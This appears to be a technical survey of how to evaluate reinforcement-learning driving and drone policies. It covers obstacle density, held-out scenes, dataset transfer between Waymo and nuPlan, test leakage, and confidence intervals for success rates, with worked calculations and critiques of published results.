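### The setting and the density it produces

MetaDrive's documentation counts the obstacles on one map of five curves and the vehicles in ten generated scenes:

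| Setting | Low value | High value | Increase in setting | Increase in count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `accident_prob` | 0.1: 12 obstacles | 1.0: 27 obstacles | 10 times | 2.25 times |
| `traffic_density` | 0.1: 8.0 vehicles on average | 0.5: 43.4 vehicles on average | 5 times | 5.4 times |

In this example, the number of vehicles is close to proportional to the setting, even though the developers warn that the two have no obvious relationship. The number of obstacles is not close to proportional, and the documentation gives no formula for it. The example uses only one map with one scene seed, so chance may account for some of the mismatch.

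Plotting crash rate against `accident_prob` can therefore mislead. Suppose the crash rate rises from 22% to 42% as `accident_prob` increases from 0.1 to 1.0. On this map, the number of obstacles little more than doubled, but a reader could assume it rose tenfold and conclude that the policy coped well.

PGDrive's traffic density setting is in vehicles per lane per 10 metres, so the default of 0.1 puts 30 vehicles on each kilometre of a three-lane road. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) gives the same figure for its MetaDrive scenes.

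Traffic density can also change during an episode. In trigger mode, MetaDrive deletes cars once they reach their destination, so traffic thins out, whereas respawn mode maintains the density. Two papers that both report a density setting of 0.1 may therefore have tested their policies in different traffic.

### More obstacles mean more chances to crash

Suppose a policy passes each obstacle with probability s, independently of the others, and can fail in no other way. On a route with n obstacles:

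crash rate = 1 − sⁿ

With s = 0.98, the policy finishes without a crash 78% of the time if there are 12 obstacles and 58% of the time if there are 27. Its crash rate nearly doubles, from 22% to 42%, although its chance of avoiding each obstacle is unchanged. Long routes are harder than short ones for the same reason, since they also give the policy more chances to fail.

The formula can also be used to calculate s from a measured crash rate. If the crash rate with 27 obstacles were 55%, s would be 0.45 to the power 1/27, or about 0.971. The policy would then fail at 2.9% of obstacles instead of 2%, so the added obstacles alone could not explain the increase in crashes.

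Density also affects how well a test separates two policies:

| Obstacles | Finishes cleanly with s = 0.98 | Finishes cleanly with s = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 78% | 89% |
| 27 | 58% | 76% |
| 69 | 25% | 50% |
| 200 | 2% | 13% |

In every row, the better policy fails half as often at each obstacle. Their success rates differ most at about 69 obstacles. The difference shrinks on emptier roads, where both policies usually arrive, and on roads so full that both usually fail.

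n should include only the obstacles the ego vehicle has to deal with. A barrier on a side road that the route never enters doesn't count. A row of five cones in one lane may take only a single lane change to avoid, which makes it more like one obstacle than five.

### When obstacles interact

Obstacles are harder to pass when they are close together. Suppose a cone blocks the ego vehicle's lane and a second cone, a little further on, blocks the lane it has to move into. The car must shift sideways by 3.5 metres and then back. With a sideways acceleration of at most 5 m/s², each shift takes about 1.7 seconds, which is 19 metres of road at 40 km/h and 37 metres at 80 km/h. If the cones are 25 metres apart, only the slower car can return to its lane in time, even though either cone alone would be easy to avoid.

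Some layouts leave no way through at any speed. Consider a 400-metre road with three lanes, divided into 40 sections of 10 metres, giving 120 cells. Each cell contains an obstacle with probability b. All three lanes of a section are blocked with probability b³, so the share of roads with no fully blocked section is (1 − b³)⁴⁰. The last column below multiplies this share by the exposure effect, again with s = 0.98.

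| Average number of obstacles | Roads without a full blockage | Clean arrivals if every road were open | Clean arrivals overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 96% | 78% | 75% |
| 27 | 63% | 58% | 37% |
| 36 | 33% | 48% | 16% |

Tripling the density from 12 to 36 obstacles raises the share of blocked roads from 4% to 67%. More training could reduce failures from exposure by raising s, but blocked roads need a different remedy. These figures are only an illustration, because MetaDrive's Object Manager may place its obstacles quite differently.

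Human drivers succeeded in 97% of the drives that Li and colleagues recorded in MetaDrive's safety task, so few of those scenes can have been impassable. However, some of the successes may have been on roads that nobody could have driven without a collision.

Obstacle density can also change the share of failures that are crashes. The policy that fails in 22% of episodes with 12 obstacles fails in 42% with 27. Suppose it drives off the road in a quarter of its failures with 12 obstacles but in three quarters with 27, because there is less room to steer. Its off-road rate would rise from about 5% to 32% while its crash rate fell from about 16% to 11%, so a paper that reported only crashes would make the crowded road look safer.

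When a crash ends the episode, extra obstacles also push the off-road rate down, because more cars crash before they reach the point where they would have left the road. This is an effect of competing risks. Suppose a route has 10 segments and a constant off-road hazard of 0.02 per segment. If extra obstacles raise the crash hazard from 0.02 to 0.10 per segment, the off-road rate falls from 16.5% to 11.6%. The off-road rate can therefore rise or fall with density, depending on which effect is stronger.

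### A critical speed in a random forest

In the road example, the share of passable scenes falls quickly but smoothly. Karaman and Frazzoli (2012), in *High-speed Flight in an Ergodic Forest*, proved that on an endless obstacle field the change can be abrupt. They asked whether a bird that flies through a flat, infinite forest at a fixed speed can keep going forever without hitting a tree. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

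- The random process that places the trees is ergodic. Roughly, it is statistically the same everywhere, and trees in one area are almost independent of trees far away.
- The bird can fly the same manoeuvres anywhere in the forest.
- Any path that the bird can fly at one speed, it can also fly at a lower speed.

There is then a critical speed, which may be zero or infinite. Below it, a collision-free path that leads ever further from the start exists with probability one. Above it, with probability one, no such path exists, and the bird eventually hits a tree even if it knows in advance where every tree is.

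The proof uses the fact that, in an ergodic forest, any event that doesn't depend on where the forest is centred has a probability of 0 or 1. The existence of an endless path is such an event. Flying faster can only remove paths, so the probability that an endless path exists can switch from 1 to 0 only once as speed increases.

Karaman and Frazzoli also bounded the critical speed for a simple case. The trees all have radius r and stand at independent random positions, with an average of ρ trees per unit of area. The bird flies forward at a constant v times its maximum sideways speed, so the area it can reach is a cone with the angle α = 2 arctan(1/v). Then:

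- an endless path exists if ρr² / sin α < ln(1/√p)
- no endless path exists if ρr² / sin α > d/2

Both constants come from percolation theory, the study of when random patches join into an endless connected region. p is at most 0.866, and d is about 4.4. For a fast bird, sin α is close to 2/v, so a path certainly exists if ρr²v is below about 0.14 and certainly doesn't if ρr²v is above about 4.4. With r = 1 and one tree per 100 units of area, the critical v is between 14 and 440. Doubling the tree density halves both limits.

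Because that range is wide, Karaman and Frazzoli also simulated forests of about 50,000 trees, with 200 forests for each combination of density and speed. The results changed rapidly near the critical speed, and the transition seemed to become sharper in larger forests. They also showed how two nearby trees can trap a bird that could have avoided either one alone, just as the two cones trap the fast car.

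Roads differ from this forest. A car can brake and its route is finite, so the threshold is less sharp. But a step limit imposes a minimum average speed, so the car can't always slow down. The theorem also assumes complete knowledge, whereas a driving policy observes only part of the road, so the policy may fail at speeds where a path exists.

In Karaman and Frazzoli's counterexample for forests that are not ergodic, a process produces a sparse forest with probability q and a dense one otherwise. The probability of an endless path is then q, instead of 0 or 1. A test set that mixes sparse and dense scenes behaves similarly, so a success rate of 50% could come from a policy that succeeds about half the time at every density or from one that succeeds in every sparse scene and fails in every dense one.

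### PGDrive's density experiment

Crowded scenes are harder for any policy because they offer more chances to crash, but a policy may also have learned to drive only in the traffic it trained on. To test for this in PGDrive, Li and colleagues trained one group of policies at a fixed traffic density of 0.1 and another at densities that varied from 0 to 0.4, then tested both at densities of up to 0.6. On a three-lane road, a density of 0.6 means 180 vehicles per kilometre, or one every 17 metres in each lane.

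The policies trained on varied traffic did consistently better, including at densities of 0.5 and 0.6, which neither group had encountered in training. Both groups drove through equally heavy traffic at each density, so exposure can't explain the difference. Li and colleagues conclude that policies can overfit to the traffic density they were trained on.

The experiment doesn't establish that variety was the cause. If the varied densities were spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, they averaged 0.2, so this group also trained in twice as much traffic. A third group trained at a fixed 0.2 would have distinguished between the two explanations. The experiment varied only the density of moving vehicles, which can brake for the ego vehicle, so the result may not apply to cones and barriers.

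### NoCrash's three traffic levels

The NoCrash benchmark for CARLA made traffic density a standard part of testing. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) defined its three traffic levels, Empty, Regular and Dense. Each level has 25 episodes, with the same starting points and destinations across levels, so differences between the levels come from the traffic rather than the routes. An episode fails if the car has a collision above a set severity or runs out of time.

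The table gives success rates for three imitation policies. CIL is an earlier method, CILR uses a larger network, and CILRS also learns to predict the car's own speed. Each cell gives the rate in the training town and weather, then the rate in a new town and weather.

| Policy | Empty | Regular | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIL | 79%, 24% | 60%, 13% | 21%, 2% |
| CILR | 92%, 66% | 72%, 54% | 28%, 13% |
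| CILRS | 97%, 90% | 83%, 56% | 42%, 24% |

On empty roads, CILRS's success rate fell by 7 percentage points when the town and weather were new. Going from Empty to Dense traffic lowered it by 55 points in the familiar town and 66 in the new one. Codevilla and colleagues conclude that large numbers of vehicles and pedestrians lower the performance of learned policies much more than new surroundings do.

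Some of that drop comes from exposure to more obstacles. *Scaling Vision-based End-to-End Driving with Multi-View Attention Learning* (2023) lists 15 vehicles and 50 pedestrians for Regular traffic, and 70 vehicles and 150 pedestrians for Dense. It doesn't specify which town these counts apply to. If they apply to the new town, Dense has 4.7 times as many vehicles there as Regular and 3 times as many pedestrians.

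In the new town, CILRS's success rate in Regular traffic is 62% of its rate on empty roads. If each encounter stayed equally risky, 3 to 4.7 times as many encounters would reduce the success rate in Dense traffic to between 10% and 22%. The measured rate was 24%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, so the additional encounters are enough to explain it. For CILR, the same calculation gives 26% to 36%, but the measured rate was only 13%.

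CILR may suffer more from what Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem, in which a stopped car doesn't start again. Dense traffic makes a car stop more often. Codevilla and colleagues added speed prediction to CILRS to reduce this problem.

If the counts do belong to the new town, the policies had also never trained in traffic as heavy as the Dense level. The training town has 2.9 kilometres of road, and its recordings include 30 to 70 vehicles, or 10 to 24 per kilometre. The new town has 1.4 kilometres of road, so Dense traffic there means 50 vehicles per kilometre. As in PGDrive, a low success rate in heavy traffic could be partly due to the range of densities in training.

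Later researchers found that the Dense level could be too crowded to drive through. According to *Scaling Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the default Dense setting always leads to deadlocks at intersections. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021) added a Busy level between Regular and Dense to avoid the congestion. Yet the reinforcement learning policy in *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) reached success rates of 95.38% and 91.20% in Dense traffic, so not every episode ended in a deadlock. Differences between CARLA versions may explain the conflicting results, since the original benchmark ran on version 0.8.4 and the Busy level on 0.9.11. Scenes at the same named level may therefore not be equally passable in every study.

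### Density in recent studies

Many recent tests vary more than obstacle density between difficulty levels. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) uses Easy, Medium and Hard maps in MetaDrive with increasing traffic, but the Hard map also adds roundabouts and intersections. If a policy crashes more on Hard, either change could be the reason.

The Easy, Medium and Hard levels may not be in order of difficulty. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* reports catastrophe rates of 30.0% on Easy, 41.0% on Medium and 28.3% on Hard for its baseline under an earlier setting. Variation between training runs may explain some of these differences, because two groups of policies trained identically on Hard differed by almost as much as Medium and Hard do here.

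*DexDICE* (2026) uses MetaDrive tasks whose names combine a difficulty level with a density label, such as "hardmean" and "harddense". The average return was lower on "harddense" than on "hardmean" in seven of eleven results, higher in three and the same in one. The returns appear to be rescaled for each task, which makes them hard to compare across densities.

Drone researchers have varied obstacle density more directly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) raised the number of obstacles between neighbouring gates from two to five and, in a separate test, shifted the gates by up to a metre. Success was 100% with two obstacles and dropped to 76.7% and 70% in the hardest settings. Changing one factor at a time separates the effect of obstacles from the effect of changes in the track.

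*Aero-VPA* (2026) tested six versions of a drone policy in sparse, medium and dense worlds, with 60 missions at each density. In the dense worlds, no version completed more than 4 missions without a runtime shield, a safety layer that works alongside the policy. With the shield, they completed between 17 and 28. The unshielded versions all scored so close to zero in the dense worlds that those results alone could hardly distinguish them. Across all densities, the shield turned most collisions into successes or timeouts.

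### What a density test should report

A test should measure obstacle density by counting the obstacles actually present after each reset and dividing by the length of the route. The average density alone isn't enough, because two sets of scenes can have the same average but very different shares of blocked roads. Ideally, the paper would also give the spacing between obstacles and the number of each type, since a cone leaves more room to pass than a broken-down van.

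The next figure is the share of scenes at each density that are solvable, meaning that some route arrives within the step limit without touching anything. A planner that knows where all the obstacles are can estimate this share by searching for such a route. If it finds none, the scene may be blocked or the planner may be too weak, unless its search covers every possible route. A human driver's failure doesn't prove that a scene is blocked either, and in the safety environment only drives without a collision should count as successes. A policy that succeeds in 60% of scenes is close to the maximum if 63% are solvable, but well below it if all of them are.

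Studies should plot the success, crash, off-road and timeout rates separately against the measured density. *InDRiVE* moves toward this by running 50 episodes for each combination of town, route, method and traffic density. The drone study, with 37 obstacles in every room, measures performance at only one density.

The comparison is cleanest if the scenes differ only in their obstacles. NoCrash keeps its routes fixed for this reason. A simulator could also build each denser scene by adding obstacles to a sparser one. Any scene that is blocked at one density then stays blocked at all higher densities. If a policy fails only after obstacles are added, those obstacles caused the failure, provided that neither the traffic nor the policy's actions vary randomly between runs. The policy still needs to be tested on roads it has not trained on, or the rates will describe driving on memorized maps.

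## What a held-out set of scenes can show

A policy that has memorized its training maps can do well on them and fail on other roads. Researchers therefore keep some scenes out of training and test only on those. With generated scenes, they only need two separate ranges of seeds. The example in MetaDrive's documentation trains on scenes 1000 to 1999 and tests on scenes 0 to 199.

The generalisation gap compares the two sets:

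generalisation gap = success rate on training scenes − success rate on held-out scenes

The gap is the training rate minus the held-out rate for success, and the held-out rate minus the training rate for crashes and off-road driving, so a positive gap always means worse driving on new scenes. The gap means little without the held-out rate, because a policy that fails in every scene has a gap of zero.

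A test supports claims only about the ways in which the test scenes differ from the training scenes. Scenes 0 to 199 are new draws from the same generator, with the same block types, traffic model and physics. The success rate on them is a good estimate for scene 5000, but not for a street in Boston. To support a broader claim, the tester has to hold out something bigger than seeds:

| Held out | What is new in the test | Example |
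|---|---|---|
| Seeds | road layout and starting traffic | PGDrive, 1 to 1,000 training scenes |
| Densities | number of vehicles or obstacles | PGDrive, from a density of 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Road types | kinds of road block, or how they join | PGDrive, from one block to three |
| Datasets | cities, maps, traffic and recording methods | from Waymo to nuPlan |
| Simulators | physics, sensors and termination rules | from PufferDrive to CARLA |

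The table is ordered roughly from the narrowest claim to the broadest, but a good result in one row doesn't guarantee one in the rows above it. For example, the nuPlan scenes that Keswani and Bhattacharyya used average 52 vehicles, and their Waymo scenes average 85. Transferring a policy from Waymo to nuPlan therefore tests it on a new dataset but not in heavier traffic.

### Seven training sets in PGDrive

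To find out how many scenes a policy needs, Li and colleagues built seven training sets in PGDrive, ranging from 1 to 1,000 scenes. They trained separate policies on each set with both PPO and SAC, and tested them all on the same held-out scenes. They repeated each experiment five times.

Policies trained on a single map did much better on that map than on the test scenes. With more training scenes, the test success rate rose and the crash and off-road rates fell, until the test results roughly matched the training results. SAC generalized better than PPO, although it trained for one million steps and PPO trained for ten million. Li and colleagues report the same pattern in the MetaDrive paper. Both papers show these rates as curves, without a table of values.

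The fall in both failure rates is stronger evidence than a fall in one would be. When either a crash or a road departure ends the episode, the two are competing risks, so fewer departures alone would have raised the crash rate. However, the gap between training and test results narrowed partly because the policies did worse on their training scenes as the number of those scenes grew.

SAC's million steps amount to about 28 hours of driving, or 100 seconds per scene if spread evenly over 1,000 scenes. That is enough for only a few episodes. A policy can hardly memorize a road from so little practice, so what it learns has to work on many roads.

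Test maps generated from new seeds can also repeat the block sequences of training maps. A map of three blocks, with seven possible types for each, can have 343 sequences of block types. If all were equally likely, a training set of 10 maps would contain the sequences of 3% of test maps, a set of 100 would contain 25%, and a set of 1,000 would contain 95%. Traffic and road curvature would still differ, so with 1,000 training scenes, the test mostly measures whether a policy can handle new versions of familiar layouts.

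### Collisions on unfamiliar maps

The same overfitting affects safety. In PGDrive's safety environment, Li and colleagues trained PPO with reward shaping and with a Lagrangian penalty, again on training sets of different sizes. With few training scenes, both methods had a low safety cost in training but a high one in the test. Training on more scenes lowered the test cost. They got the same result when they repeated the experiment in MetaDrive.

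A cost limit can't prevent a policy from memorizing its training scenes, because the algorithm only measures cost on those scenes. A policy trained on one map could learn where every cone stands. Its average cost would then drop below the limit, so the penalty for hitting things would fall towards zero. The cones stand elsewhere on the next map, and the policy may never have learned to detect them.

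A driving policy can reach a low training cost by learning to avoid obstacles well or by memorizing the training scenes. Readers of a safety result can tell which happened only if the policy was tested on held-out scenes.

### A guarantee for new draws

Testing on held-out scenes gives an estimate of how a policy will do on new draws from the generator. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, show how to get a mathematical guarantee from the training scenes alone. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". The method makes three main assumptions:

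- The training environments are independent draws from one distribution, which nobody needs to know, and new environments come from the same distribution.
- The researcher can run any policy in the training environments and give each run a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.
- Training produces a probability distribution over policies instead of a single policy. The robot draws a policy from it before it sets off.

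Let P₀ be a distribution over policies that the researcher chooses before seeing the training environments, and P the distribution after training. With N training environments, a standard form of the PAC-Bayes bound is:

D(p‖q) ≤ [D(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N / δ)] / N

Here p is the average crash rate in the training environments and q is the expected crash rate in new ones. The bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For two crash rates it is:

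D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

To get the guarantee, the researcher calculates the right-hand side of the bound and finds the largest q that satisfies it. The D(P‖P₀) term penalizes complexity, because memorizing many particular environments requires moving P far from P₀, which weakens the guarantee. The training algorithm therefore searches for a P that has a low crash rate but stays close to P₀.

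For example, suppose the training crash rate is 5%, D(P‖P₀) is 10 and δ is 0.01. With 100 training environments, the bound guarantees a crash rate of at most 28% in new ones. This limit falls to about 10% with 1,000 training environments and about 6.5% with 10,000. As in PGDrive, good results in a few scenes guarantee little about performance in new ones.

Majumdar and colleagues applied the method to a simulated ground vehicle that steers around obstacles with a depth sensor. With 1,000 training environments, they guaranteed an expected collision-free rate of at least 87.9%, or a crash rate of at most 12.1%. For a small drone, the guarantee was 88.6%. The real drone, flying with a simulated depth sensor, then succeeded in 18 of 20 trials in a netted area. This result agrees with the guarantee but is a weak check on it, because the guarantee covers environments drawn from the training distribution,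 and real flights may differ from the simulated ones.

Scenes generated from seeds fit the first assumption well, because the generator makes each one by the same random procedure. Hand-picked scenes and recordings from another city don't satisfy it. Majumdar and colleagues also extend the guarantee to test environments from a different distribution. The guarantee covers only the average over sparse and dense scenes.

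### New combinations and new physics

Li and colleagues next changed the structure of the maps in PGDrive. They trained one policy on 100 scenes with three blocks each and another on 300 scenes with one block each, so both trained on 300 blocks. Both policies learned to solve their training scenes, but the one trained on single-block scenes did worse on held-out maps with three blocks.

Longer routes alone would cause some drop, but both policies drove the same test maps, so length doesn't explain the difference between them. One likely reason is that a policy trained on single blocks began every block in training from a starting position, whereas on a longer map it enters the second block at whatever speed and angle it left the first.

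This result is a reason not to test each difficulty separately in obstacle fields. A policy that can get past a cone on a straight road and drive through an empty roundabout may still fail when a cone stands at the roundabout's exit.

The car's physics can also differ between training and test. One MetaDrive environment varies the ego vehicle's mass, engine force, brakes, steering and wheel friction. MetaDrive's developers suggest training with a friction of 1.0 to 1.4 and testing with 0.6 to 1.0, which makes the test harder. In PGDrive, policies trained at a friction of 0.6 generalized better than those trained at 1.0. Braking and turning are harder with less grip, so the policies trained at 0.6 may have learned to leave more room for error.

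### From generated roads to recorded ones

The MetaDrive paper also tests whether training on generated roads helps a policy drive on real ones. Li and colleagues took 1,000 training scenes and 100 test scenes from Waymo's recordings, with no scene in both sets, and ran three experiments under log replay.

In the first experiment, they trained SAC on nine sets of different sizes, all from the Waymo recordings. As with the generated scenes, training on more scenes improved the test results. With more than 100 training scenes, however, the policies did slightly better on the test scenes than on the training scenes.

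This negative gap probably reflects easier test scenes rather than better driving on unfamiliar roads. Li and colleagues selected the test scenes by hand but took the training scenes straight from the raw data, including noisy and invalid ones. Suppose 10% of the training scenes are impossible to complete and the policy succeeds in 90% of the rest. Its training success rate is then 81%. If it succeeds in 85% of the cleaned test scenes, its test success rate is 4 percentage points higher, although it does 5 points worse than on the training scenes that can be completed. The gap measures memorization only if both sets are equally difficult, so the same filter should apply to both.

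In the second experiment, the PPO policies trained on generated maps drove in the Waymo test scenes. Training on more generated scenes had improved their results on generated scenes with new seeds, but it didn't improve their results on these real scenes.

The third experiment used training sets of 100 scenes in which 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% were real. The success rate on the real test scenes rose with the share of real scenes in training. The training success rate fell, which suggests that the real scenes were harder to learn. Each added real scene replaced a generated one, so the experiment shows that real scenes improve performance on this test more than generated ones do. It doesn't show whether 70 real scenes with 30 generated ones are better than 70 real scenes alone.

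In a larger comparison, Li and colleagues used ScenarioNet to train some PPO policies on 40,000 generated scenes and others on 40,000 nuPlan recordings, with five seeds for each training set. They tested both groups on 5,000 held-out nuPlan recordings. Training began with short, fairly straight routes and moved to harder ones once the policy succeeded in 75% of episodes. An episode ended when the car arrived, reached the time limit or strayed 2.5 metres from the recorded path.

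The policies trained on generated scenes again did badly on real ones. They hadn't learned to drive fast, and they often stood still until other vehicles were far away. Such failures count as timeouts, so the crash rate alone could have made these policies look careful. Policies trained on real scenes from nuPlan also did poorly without the gradual increase in difficulty.

The off-road rate was a problem in this test because in Boston, nuPlan's recording car sometimes left the drivable area to get around cones or barriers. Li and colleagues therefore did not penalize a policy for leaving the drivable area or end the episode when it did. They counted departures from the recorded path instead, which has the same drawback as MetaDrive's 4-metre rule. The off-road rate could pose the same problem in simulators with scattered obstacles.

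### Between Waymo and nuPlan

Even if generated roads are too unlike real ones, training on one real dataset might prepare a policy for another. Keswani and Bhattacharyya took 5,000 training scenes and 1,000 validation scenes from Waymo, and the same numbers from nuPlan's Boston recordings. They trained their five algorithms on each dataset, with and without SRPL, using four training seeds, and tested all the policies on both validation sets without further training. The table averages the published rates over the ten methods.

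| Tested on | Trained on | Success rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Waymo | 84.7% | 18.3% |
| Waymo | nuPlan | 72.1% | 30.0% |
| nuPlan | nuPlan | 74.7% | 18.5% |
| nuPlan | Waymo | 68.0% | 11.8% |

Keswani and Bhattacharyya conclude that policies transfer better from Waymo to nuPlan than the other way. The averages support this if we compare policies on the same test. On the Waymo test, policies trained on nuPlan succeed 12.6 percentage points less often than those trained on Waymo, while on the nuPlan test, policies trained on Waymo succeed only 6.7 points less often than those trained on nuPlan. But the averages point the other way if we compare the same policies across the two tests. Policies trained on Waymo succeed 16.7 points less often on nuPlan than on Waymo, while those trained on nuPlan succeed only 2.6 points less often on Waymo than on nuPlan.

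The first comparison is better because both groups of policies drive the same scenes. The second is also affected by the difference in difficulty between the two tests. Even policies trained on nuPlan succeed less often on nuPlan than policies trained on Waymo do on Waymo.

The averages also hide large differences between methods. P3O, one of the five algorithms, has the opposite asymmetry when combined with SRPL. On the Waymo test, its success rate was 93% after training on Waymo and 92% after training on nuPlan. On the nuPlan test, it was 85% after training on nuPlan but 56% after training on Waymo.

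Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that Waymo's greater diversity explains the asymmetry. They cite the fact that Waymo scenes have, on average, more vehicles, longer routes (130 metres compared with 90) and more intersections. These averages measure how large and busy the scenes are, not how much they vary, and nuPlan has nearly twice as many pedestrians per scene. To isolate diversity, one could train on equally busy subsets of Waymo that differ only in how varied their scenes are.

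On the nuPlan test, the Waymo policies left the road less often than the nuPlan policies, but they arrived less often too. In at least 20% of their episodes on average, they neither arrived nor left the road, compared with at least 7% for the nuPlan policies. Many of these episodes were presumably timeouts, but the study has no separate timeout or crash rate.

The OnCRPO policy without SRPL also shows why a crash rate is needed alongside success and off-road rates. On the Waymo test, it had a higher success rate after training on nuPlan than after training on Waymo (90% instead of 82%) and a lower off-road rate (16% instead of 22%), but its average cost was also higher (7.61 instead of 2.61). Only collisions and driving off the road add to the cost, so the policy trained on nuPlan either spent much more time in contact with other road users or stayed off the road for longer when it left.

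### From Waymo to nuPlan and Argoverse 2 with self-play

Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained policies by self-play on Waymo scenes in PufferDrive, then tested how well they transferred to nuPlan and Argoverse 2 without further training (*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*).

The UncArms method gives half of the cars in each training episode an extra reward for making their three nearest neighbours less certain. It measures uncertainty by running the policy network five times with random parts switched off and comparing the results. The other half learn to drive normally in these confusing situations. In the test, every car controlled by the policy drives normally.

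The table compares UncArms with ordinary self-play, using four training seeds for each. Marvi and colleagues define the score as the share of cars that reach their goal without a collision.

| Test scenes | Method | Score | Collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | UncArms | 99.41% | 2.25% | 1.13% |
| Waymo | Ordinary self-play | 99.29% | 1.92% | 0.87% |
| nuPlan | UncArms | 99.12% | 9.53% | 1.15% |
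| nuPlan | Ordinary self-play | 97.97% | 9.61% | 1.36% |
| Argoverse 2 | UncArms | 82.39% | 9.84% | 26.67% |
| Argoverse 2 | Ordinary self-play | 78.03% | 9.66% | 30.07% |

The two methods score almost the same on Waymo but differ by 1.15 points on nuPlan and 4.36 points on Argoverse 2. Held-out scenes from the training dataset would not have revealed most of this difference. It comes mainly from one method reaching more goals, since their collision rates are nearly equal on both new datasets.

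The collision rates rise from about 2% on Waymo to almost 10% on the other datasets, but the increase may come from how the other cars were driven rather than from the new roads. The policy drove all the cars in the Waymo test but only the ego vehicle in the other tests, where the rest of the traffic followed recorded paths without reacting (log replay). A Waymo test with log replay would have separated the effect of the traffic from that of the dataset.

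The off-road rates on Argoverse 2 also can't be compared with the others. That dataset has no marked road edges, so Marvi and colleagues used the outline of the drivable area instead. The simulator counts some legal turns as leaving the road because this outline cuts diagonally across open intersections.

Another problem is that the published score and collision rate on nuPlan can't both be shares of the same episodes under the stated definitions. If 9.53% of cars collide, at most 90.47% can reach the goal without a collision, but the score is 99.12%. One possible reason is that PufferDrive can send a car back to its start after it reaches the goal, so one episode can contain several attempts. Comparing the two methods within a column is safer than combining columns.

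All of these tests stayed in one simulator. When Sisask and colleagues moved their policies from PufferDrive to CARLA, most of the red-light violations they examined came from a difference between the simulators' rules. A lower score in a new simulator can therefore have little to do with driving skill. Checking which rules differ before the test, and reporting failures by cause afterwards, helps to separate the effects of rule differences from poor driving.

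### How test scenes leak into training

A split by seed can fail even when no scene is in both sets. During training, researchers save many versions of a policy, called checkpoints, and usually publish results for one of them. The sample code in MetaDrive's documentation runs the test environment after every round of training. This helps researchers follow progress, but if they then pick the checkpoint with the best test result, they have used the test scenes to choose the policy.

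If 20 checkpoints each succeeded in 80% of all possible scenes and their results were independent, the best of them would score about 85% on 200 test scenes by luck. The effect is smaller in practice, because checkpoints from one training run tend to fail in the same scenes. Choosing the checkpoint on a third set of scenes avoids this bias. In MetaDrive's example, scenes 200 to 999 are unused, so a researcher could choose the checkpoint on some of those and run scenes 0 to 199 only once, at the end.

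The same applies to choosing reward weights or network sizes. Keswani and Bhattacharyya report their results on the validation scenes and don't describe a third set. If they also used those scenes to choose settings or checkpoints, their rates are somewhat too optimistic.

Near-duplicate scenes are harder to notice. Suppose a researcher trains a policy on MetaDrive's scenes 0 to 199 with three blocks and tests it on scenes 0 to 199 with five blocks. Maps with the same seed can share a stretch of road, so the policy may have been trained on more than half of each test map, even though the longer maps appear to be new. Using a separate seed range for each setting avoids this.

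ScenarioNet has a tool that splits a dataset into training and test sets with no scenes in common, but recordings in the two sets may still show the same junction. This is especially likely when all the scenes come from one city, as with the Boston recordings. A tester would have to split the data by location to claim that a policy can handle unfamiliar streets.

Finally, simulator updates can change results. Li and colleagues note that their results on MetaDrive's multi-agent benchmarks with version 0.2.5 differ from those in an earlier paper because of updates to the simulator. An update to the map generator could also turn the same seed into a different road, so two papers that both report results on scenes 0 to 199 may have used different scenes. Naming the simulator version and saving the scenes both help. ScenarioNet can convert generated scenes into files, which keeps the roads and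 recorded traffic fixed even if the generator changes. An update to the physics or the termination rules would still affect the rates, so old and new policies should drive the saved scenes in the same simulator version.

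## Uncertainty from few test episodes and few training seeds

Chance affects a measured rate during both training and testing. A training run produces one of the many policies that the same code could have produced, and the test covers a limited number of scenes, which may be easier or harder than usual.

### How many episodes a rate needs

Suppose a policy succeeds with probability p in a randomly drawn scene, and the tester draws N scenes independently. The measured success rate then varies from test to test, with a standard deviation called the standard error:

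standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

If a policy's true success rate is 80%, the standard error of the measured rate is 5.7 percentage points with 50 test episodes and 2.8 with 200. Halving the standard error takes four times as many episodes. About 95% of such tests give a rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. The standard error is calculated the same way for crash and off-road rates.

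Testers don't know p, so they usually put the measured rate in its place. That works badly near 0% and 100%. A policy that arrives in 8 of 8 episodes gets a standard error of zero, as if eight drives had settled the question. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every possible p for which the measured rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that p. If p̂ is the measured rate and z = 1.96, the interval extends one half-width to either side of its centre:

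centre = (p̂ + z²/2N) / (1 + z²/N)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/N) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N²)

| Result | Measured rate ± 1.96 standard errors | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 100% to 100% | 68% to 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% |
| 40 of 50 | 69% to 91% | 67% to 89% |
| 160 of 200 | 74% to 86% | 74% to 85% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 78% to 82% | 77% to 82% |

The real drone that Majumdar and colleagues flew succeeded in 18 out of 20 flights. That result is consistent with their guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, but it would be just as consistent with 72%.

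Wu and colleagues used eight trajectories for their obstacle test, and their teacher policy and the three planners that could pause the simulation completed all of them. A driver with success probability p completes all eight with probability p⁸, which falls to 2.5% at p = 63%. The exact 95% interval for a perfect score therefore runs from 63% to 100%, so a driver with that score could still fail on more than a third of similar routes.

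Wu and colleagues report a success rate of 0.85 for their policy on this set, which a single run of eight routes can't produce. The figure may be an average over several runs (34 arrivals in 40 would fit) or a typo for 0.88. If the policy completed seven of the eight routes, its Wilson interval is 53% to 98%. The planners that had to run in real time completed two, which gives an interval of 7% to 59%. Eight routes are therefore enough to detect a very large difference but not a moderate one.

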